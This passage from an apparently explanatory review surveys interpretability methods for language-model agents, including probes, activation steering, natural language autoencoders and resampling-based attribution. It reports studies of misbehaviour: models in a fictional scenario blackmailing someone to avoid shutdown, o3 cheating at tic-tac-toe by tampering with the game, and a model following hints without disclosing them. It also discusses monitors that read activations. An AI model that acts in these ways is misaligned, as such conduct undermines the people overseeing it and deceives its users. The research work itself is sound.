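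The false alarms would still be a problem in practice, because loops are rarer in ordinary use than in the test, where they made up about half of the runs. For the 7B DeepSeek model, the system detected 74% of loops and raised false alarms in 24% of normal runs. If 75 of 1,000 runs contained a loop, which is the rate on SuperGPQA, the system would catch about 56 and raise 222 false alarms, so only one alarm in five would be correct. That error rate might be acceptable if an alarm only prompts a closer look, but not if it stops the model.

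### Activations translated into text

Probes and loop detectors answer a question that researchers have chosen in advance. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead describe an activation in ordinary sentences. Their input is a single activation, from one layer at one token. One language model, the verbalizer, turns it into text, and another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study. Training minimises the difference between the original activation h and the reconstruction:

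‖h − reconstructor(text)‖²

After training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations. The training objective, like that of a sparse autoencoder, scores each activation separately and ignores their order.

A single activation can still reveal what the model will do later. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". A description of the model's activation at the line break, before it had written any of the second line, mentioned "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and changed related words. They then turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation at the line break. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although the edit worked only about half the time.

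Other findings depended on reading many tokens. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In five such cases, the descriptions mentioned that language well before the model switched to it. In one, they suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The descriptions led the researchers to the source of the problem in the training data, where someone had translated the question in some examples into English but left the answer in the original language.

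The descriptions also contain invented details. If a text mentions a royal dynasty, the description may include a king who doesn't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighbouring tokens. They therefore look for themes that repeat across tokens, which recovers some of the information about time that the training objective leaves out.

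Agreement between readings at neighbouring tokens is weaker evidence than agreement between independent readings, because the activations have so much in common. If the verbalizer misreads something that both activations contain, it may make the same mistake twice. The overlap might also help explain why themes are more reliable than details. If most of an activation reflects the earlier text, as Lubana and colleagues found in smaller models, a description of the general context could be enough to reconstruct much of the activation without capturing what is new at that token.

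Another way to cover a longer span is to combine activations before interpreting them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes early work on "turn-averaged" sparse autoencoders, which use activations averaged over a whole turn of a conversation. Averaging should make lasting themes easier to detect, but it discards the order of events within the turn. For example, considering a shortcut and then rejecting it could produce the same average as rejecting it and then considering it.

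In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that improving, testing and deploying monitors that read activations was becoming more urgent. One reason is that written reasoning may become a poorer guide to what a model is doing. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A second reason is that investigations of misbehaviour, such as attacks on real computer systems, often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

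## Can activation readings explain what a language-model agent does over many steps?

Investigators who ask why an agent attacked a real computer system start with one action and work backward. A probe on the agent's activations might predict an action before the agent takes it, and editing the activations might change it. But to explain the action, investigators also have to show which earlier events mattered and how the model turned them into this action instead of another. Experiments on agents have made clear progress on prediction and control, but much less on explanation.

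### One step on a website

Aghzal and colleagues studied a common error in an agent that browses live websites. The agent runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and fairly old open-weight model. In one episode, its task was to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax. The agent could have clicked the "Shop" link, but it tried to type into a search box that was not among the available options. Each step of such an episode runs as follows:

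1. A program writes a prompt containing the task, a summary of the page, a list of available actions, and up to three of the agent's previous steps.
2. The model processes the prompt. Its activations at the last prompt token can contain anything that attention has copied there from the text, as well as a tendency towards some action.
3. The model writes a one-sentence thought and then an action, which it should copy from the list. If the model samples its tokens at random, no reading at the last prompt token can contain the outcome of those draws.
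4. The browser carries out the action, or fails to. The earlier reading can contain at most a guess about the page that follows.
5. The program writes a new prompt from the new page and the stored steps. An event from more than three steps ago can now affect the agent only through the page or through what the stored steps say about it.

Aghzal and colleagues collected 300 episodes with 2,071 actions, and 32.6% of the actions named a page element that was not on the list. A linear probe at the last prompt token predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.80 on held-out episodes. Probes at the point where the model starts to name the element did better, even in the first layer. By then the model has already written its thought and the type of action, so the text itself contains clues.

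Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the model has committed to the error before it writes anything. The probe's success is consistent with this conclusion, but the probe could instead be detecting pages on which errors are likely, such as pages without a search box. Comparing the probe with a baseline that uses only the contents of the page would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Correcting the action

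The researchers then steered the model by pushing its activations along the probe's direction. An error counted as fixed if the model now named an element on the list, and a valid action counted as broken if it no longer did. The results depended strongly on where they steered and how hard they pushed:

| Strength | Last prompt token, layer 18 | Start of the element's name, layer 17 |
|---|---|---|
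| 10 | 14.6% fixed, 0.8% broken | 43.9% fixed, 0% broken |
| 20 | 36.6% fixed, 1.5% broken | 75.6% fixed, 3.1% broken |
| 40 | 41.5% fixed, 10.8% broken | 85.4% fixed, 7.0% broken |
| 60 | 29.3% fixed, 29.5% broken | 48.8% fixed, 30.2% broken |
| 80 | 0% fixed, 100% broken | 0% fixed, 96.9% broken |

If the best result held for all the agent's actions, the error rate would fall from 32.6% to about 9.5%. That result is the best of 30 combinations of position, layer and strength, and it seems to rest on only 41 errors, since all the fix rates are multiples of 1/41. The next layer gave nearly the same rates, though, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke. But a fixed action is not always useful. If the agent clicks an irrelevant link instead of a search box that doesn't exist, the error is fixed but the agent is no closer to the car.

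Steering was much less effective at the last prompt token, where the early prediction came from. The thought the model writes after the prompt may undo the change, much as later passes undid edits in the Sokoban agent and in Ouro.

The direction's effect also depended on the prompt's format. When the researchers presented the actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a format for structured data, the same edit fixed 58.1% of errors but broke 7.0% of valid actions. The direction therefore captures something that carries over between formats, but a routine change to the software around an agent could weaken a safeguard built on it.

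### Three assumptions that agents strain

Steering corrected most errors without revealing what produced them. Aghzal and colleagues trace this gap to three assumptions behind the usual methods.

The first, localizability, is that a few components and input positions at one time step account for the behaviour. To find such components, the researchers amplified each layer's MLP tenfold and added noise to each attention head. Some of these changes caused unnatural errors. Amplifying the MLP in layer 15 produced strings such as "VA R-1000000000", whereas the model's own errors are plausible names such as "Search make, model, or keyword". The researchers also tried about 40 combinations of components. The best result came from tripling the output of all attention heads in layer 22 and halving that of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24, which fixed 8.9% of errors and broke 2.4% of valid actions.

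The 8.9% is compatible with the 85% because many components can contribute to one direction. Suppose 40 components each add 1 to an activation along the error direction, and the model makes the error whenever the total exceeds 30. Halving three components lowers the total to 38.5, so the model still makes the error, but subtracting 15 along the direction lowers it to 25 and prevents the error. The search doesn't rule out a small set of components, since there are far more combinations than anyone could test.

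The part of the input responsible for the agent's choice was just as hard to identify. When the researchers corrupted the list of actions with noise, the choice changed only if the list was the agent's sole source for the element's name. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before and could copy the name from its own history. Because feedback had created this second copy, testing only those steps would suggest that the list doesn't matter.

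Stationarity is the assumption that the computation being studied stays comparable from one step to the next. Patching, for example, swaps activations between two runs that must differ in only one respect. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create such pairs by removing the agent's chosen action from the list and rerunning the agent. Only 38% of these changes led to an invented element. One step later, the original and altered runs chose the same action in 28.1% of pairs, and their pages had a word overlap of 0.52, where 1 would mean identical vocabularies. Activations from two different pages have no clear correspondence, so swapping them would no longer test a single difference.

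Some divergence was inevitable, because the agent could not repeat an action that was no longer on the list. Live websites can also change between visits. A comparison with pairs of unaltered runs would show how much of the divergence came from the edit. A probe's direction may also change meaning within a single run, as the "factual" direction did over long conversations.

Temporal locality is the assumption that a decision is encoded at the moment it becomes visible. The probe at the last prompt token is evidence against this, because it detects a coming error before the model writes the thought, though less than one step ahead. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent's strategy had been forming over several earlier actions, which would be the more serious problem for anyone relying on snapshots.

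### Reading the links between tool calls

Other research suggests that a snapshot can contain much about the structure of a long episode. A customer-service agent might look up a customer, receive an ID, and use it several steps later to look up an order. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, tested whether Qwen3-32B represents such links. They counted two calls as linked if at least four consecutive characters from the earlier call's output reappeared in the later call's arguments. In 105 conversations in a simulated shop, they found 286 links among 1,129 pairs of calls.

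Their probe received the activations at the end of both calls, averaged over seven layers. They compared it with several alternatives:

| What the classifier received | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations at the end of both calls | 0.869 |
| Text overlap, tool names and positions of the calls | 0.830 |
| Tool names and positions | 0.823 |
| Positions only | 0.792 |
| Activations from an untrained copy of the model, and positions | 0.738 |
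| Activations, with shuffled labels (best of 500 attempts) | 0.565 |

The order of the calls explains much, but not all, of the probe's success. The probe reads the second call after the model has written it, so it isn't forecasting anything. Anyone with the transcript could find the links exactly by applying the rule that defined them, so the result matters as evidence about what the model represents.

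Sun and Kazakov replaced one ID in a tool's output with another valid one to test whether the model represents the links themselves or only the particular IDs. The decoded links hardly changed (an effect of 0.06 standard deviations), but they changed considerably when the output was replaced with an empty result (0.87). Only 32 of the 120 replaced IDs were in fields that a later call would use, which makes the 0.06 result weaker evidence. But a test on 185 recorded conversations from another benchmark, with the later calls held fixed, found similar effects of 0.02 and 0.70.

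Indirect links, where one call feeds another through a third, were even easier to decode, with an AUROC of 0.986. Part of the increase may be because the unlinked pairs used for comparison were easier to distinguish from linked ones. On a benchmark where models write the whole plan at once, without seeing any results, the activations predicted indirect links no better than call order did.

Sun and Kazakov also took 80 pairs of conversations that differed in one link and patched activations between them at the earlier call. The probe's reading at the later call shifted slightly in the expected direction, so the information travels forward, but the agent's next call never changed. The edit may have been too small, or the model may have had the same information elsewhere. So far, the links can be read from the activations, but nobody has shown that the agent uses them to choose a call.

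### A direction that starts a tool call

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found a direction that does control a simpler decision, whether to call a tool at all. When Qwen3-8B answers without first writing out its reasoning, a tool call always begins with a special marker, so the first token shows which option the model chose. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differ in a single verb. For example, the model calls a tool when asked to "write" a function and answers in text when asked to "discuss" it. They kept 500 pairs in which changing the verb changed the decision in this way.

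They calculated the average difference between the two activations at the last prompt token in layer 24, using 300 of the pairs:

v = average of [h(write) − h(discuss)]

Adding v to the activations for the "discuss" requests produced a tool call in all 200 remaining pairs, and subtracting it from the activations for the "write" requests prevented every call. With its length adjusted, v worked equally well for web searches, database queries and emails. A random vector of the same length changed none of those decisions.

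These prompts were designed to make the decision depend on one word. Gong and colleagues therefore also applied v to single decisions in realistic telephone-company support conversations, with 5,000 to 16,000 tokens of context and 16 to 43 tools. It suppressed 36.7% of tool calls and induced calls in 70.0% of cases where the model would have replied in text, compared with 1.5% and 0% for random vectors. The direction affects tool calls in long conversations, but removing it at this strength left most existing calls in place.

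Gong and colleagues also partly explain how the decision arises. Much of an agent's prompt is standing text, including tool descriptions and a template for writing a call. With the full prompt, the average probability of a call was 0.85 for neutral requests and 0.004 for requests to discuss or analyse. For both kinds of request, it was close to 1 with the template alone and close to 0 without the template. The template therefore creates a strong tendency to call tools, which words such as "discuss" suppress. When the researchers switched off the five features that contributed most to this suppression, the model called a tool in 25.5% of the "discuss" cases. A similar tendency might help explain why the agents in Sun, Liu and colleagues' experiment called tools they didn't need.

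Six other models showed the same pattern, although control was weaker in some. In Granite-3.3-8B, for example, the vector changed only 43% of decisions in the new domains. The analysis covers one choice at one token. It doesn't predict which tool the model will pick, whether the arguments will be right, or how the result will affect later steps.

### Rerunning the loop from a chosen step

Researchers can study those later effects by resampling. They keep everything before a chosen step and let the model continue from there many times. They then compare the outcomes with those of runs in which the step was different.

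Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, developed this method for written reasoning. They took ten hard mathematics problems and collected one correct and one incorrect solution to each from a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept the sentence and 100 that started just before it, so that the model could write something else in its place. They counted only replacements with a different meaning, and measured the sentence's importance as the divergence between the two distributions of final answers:

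importance = Σ p(answer without the sentence) × ln[p(answer without it) / p(answer with it)]

Suppose the model reaches the right answer in 50% of runs without the sentence and 80% with it, and gives the same wrong answer in all other runs. The importance is then 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22. If the sentence makes no difference, the importance is 0.

One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model started by multiplying five digits by four bits to get 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading 6 needs only three bits. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of reruns that ended correctly rose sharply. When the researchers made the model answer immediately after each sentence, sentence 13 seemed unimportant because the model had not yet done the resulting calculation. Across the 20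 solutions, sentences that made plans or reconsidered earlier steps were more important on average than sentences that carried out calculations.

A model can also restore an idea that researchers have removed. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled repeatedly until the idea did not reappear later in the text. They studied four models in a fictional scenario where the model blackmails someone to avoid being shut down. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence", were easy to remove, and removing them barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more. Someone reading the transcript could easily have taken the statements about survival for the motive.

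The effect of changing a step also depends on how researchers change it. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect, while similar sentences that the model itself generated at that point had a much larger effect. The model often ignored or overrode inserted text that did not fit its earlier reasoning.

Some influences have no decisive step. In another experiment, a model received multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and often followed the hint without mentioning it. Macar and colleagues copied increasingly long parts of the model's reasoning into a prompt without the hint, and the share of wrong answers usually grew gradually with the length of the copied part. The hint had biased many small choices, so searching for a single sentence that caused the error would have been misguided.

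### Resampling an agent's actions

Gerson and Aditya extended the method from sentences to actions. They had models play a version of tic-tac-toe against a strong opponent. A model could lose, give up points for a hint, or cheat by tampering with the game. They had no access to the activations of o3 and GPT-5, two older OpenAI models, but they could rerun episodes from just before and just after each action, 20 times each.

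In o3, the turning point came early. It was more likely to cheat later if it tried to read the opponent's source code, and more likely to take the hint if it went straight to a practice game. The attempt to read the code returned only an error message, so o3 can't have cheated because of anything it learned from the code. The pattern appeared in all four resampled episodes. In one, the share of reruns in which o3 took the hint rose from about 0.5 to 0.8 over several actions. With 20 reruns at each point, this rise is only about twice the standard error, so the agreement between episodes is more convincing than any single one. GPT-5 showed no clear turning point.

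Resampling is expensive. In *Thought Anchors*, the average solution had 144 sentences, so rerunning the model 100 times from every sentence of 20 solutions would take 288,000 reruns. If each rerun covered half a solution on average, the model would write about 600 million tokens. Bogdan and colleagues needed fewer reruns because they stopped once the answer had settled. Gerson and Aditya resampled only a few episodes, but their two-week project still cost about $3,000, mostly for access to the models.

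### Which step made the difference?

Reruns can also make the wrong step look responsible. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that rerunning from an early, irrelevant step also reruns the decisive step that follows, which may then turn out differently. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, gives a four-step example in which each step produces a 0 or a 1. Steps 1 and 3 are coin flips that affect nothing. Step 2 retrieves a record, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and step 4 copies the record correctly 90% of the time. The outcome is the average of steps 2 and 4. In the original run both were 1, so the outcome was 1.

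The table shows how much the average outcome changes if we redraw one step and treat the later steps in three different ways:

| Redrawn step | Later steps drawn afresh | Later steps reuse the original random numbers | Later steps keep their original values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (irrelevant) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (retrieves the record) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| 3 (irrelevant) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
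| 4 (copies the record) | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

With fresh random numbers, step 1 looks exactly as important as step 2 even though it is irrelevant, because redrawing step 1 also redraws step 2. Reusing the original random numbers removes this error. Keeping the later values fixed isolates the direct effect of step 2, which is half of its total effect. The other half passes through step 4.

Reusing the random numbers can also mislead. In one run out of ten, step 4 reverses the record instead of copying it. The outcome is then 0.5 whatever step 2 retrieves, so step 2 appears to have no effect, even though it affects the outcome in two ways that cancel out. With language models, the same random number can also select unrelated words once two texts differ.

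Shah solves this by picking the latest step at which a rerun still clearly changes the outcome. In Mahale's example, this rule always picks step 4, while Mahale's rule, which picks the step with the largest effect when random numbers are reused, chose step 2 in 52 of 60 simulated runs. Shah's rule finds the point after which the outcome was settled, whereas Mahale's finds the choice that made the difference. "The cause" of an agent's failure could mean either, so a report needs to specify which.

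*Bridge Evidence* (2026), an experiment on search agents, edits an observation rather than an action. It deletes one of ten documents from a search result, replays the agent from that step, and repeats this for every document. It attributes any change in the agent's behaviour to the missing document, which is valid only if the agent would have behaved identically in a replay with all ten documents. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a control for this problem. It restores the environment to its state before a chosen step, replaces the action, and lets the agent continue, then does the same with the original action as a placebo. If the agent succeeds in 70% of runs with the replacement and 40% with the placebo, only the 30-point difference can be attributed to the replacement.

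The protocol works because its environment is deterministic and the software checks that every replayed observation exactly matches the original. A live website may respond differently on replay, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools for these reasons.

Because the agent and its environment form a joint state, researchers may also want to change one while holding the other fixed. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes freezing the environment and editing only the history that the agent sees. With the web agent, researchers could delete the record of an earlier search and leave the page unchanged. If the agent then stopped inventing a search box, its history would be part of the cause.

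### From a decisive step to a mechanism

Resampling doesn't use activations, so it works on closed models but reveals little about what happens inside them. Gerson and Aditya can't tell whether o3 cheated more because it tried to read the code, because of the reasoning that accompanied the attempt, or both. The model's actions before the turning point were nearly the same in all episodes, so the episodes may have diverged because of a chance difference in its reasoning.

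In their open model, Bogdan and colleagues blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the predictions for later sentences changed. The results agreed only weakly with resampling, with a rank correlation of 0.20 on average, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention measures a direct effect, while resampling includes everything the model goes on to write. Like silencing units, blocking attention can also put the model in an unnatural state.

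Researchers could combine the two approaches using an open model and a resettable environment. They could use resampling to find a step that changes the outcome, restore the state just before it, edit the activations there, and let the agent finish its task many times. Gong and colleagues' vector would be a good edit to test, since they measured only whether the next reply began with a tool call. Suppressing a call might save time without affecting the result, or the agent might miss an observation it needs ten steps later.
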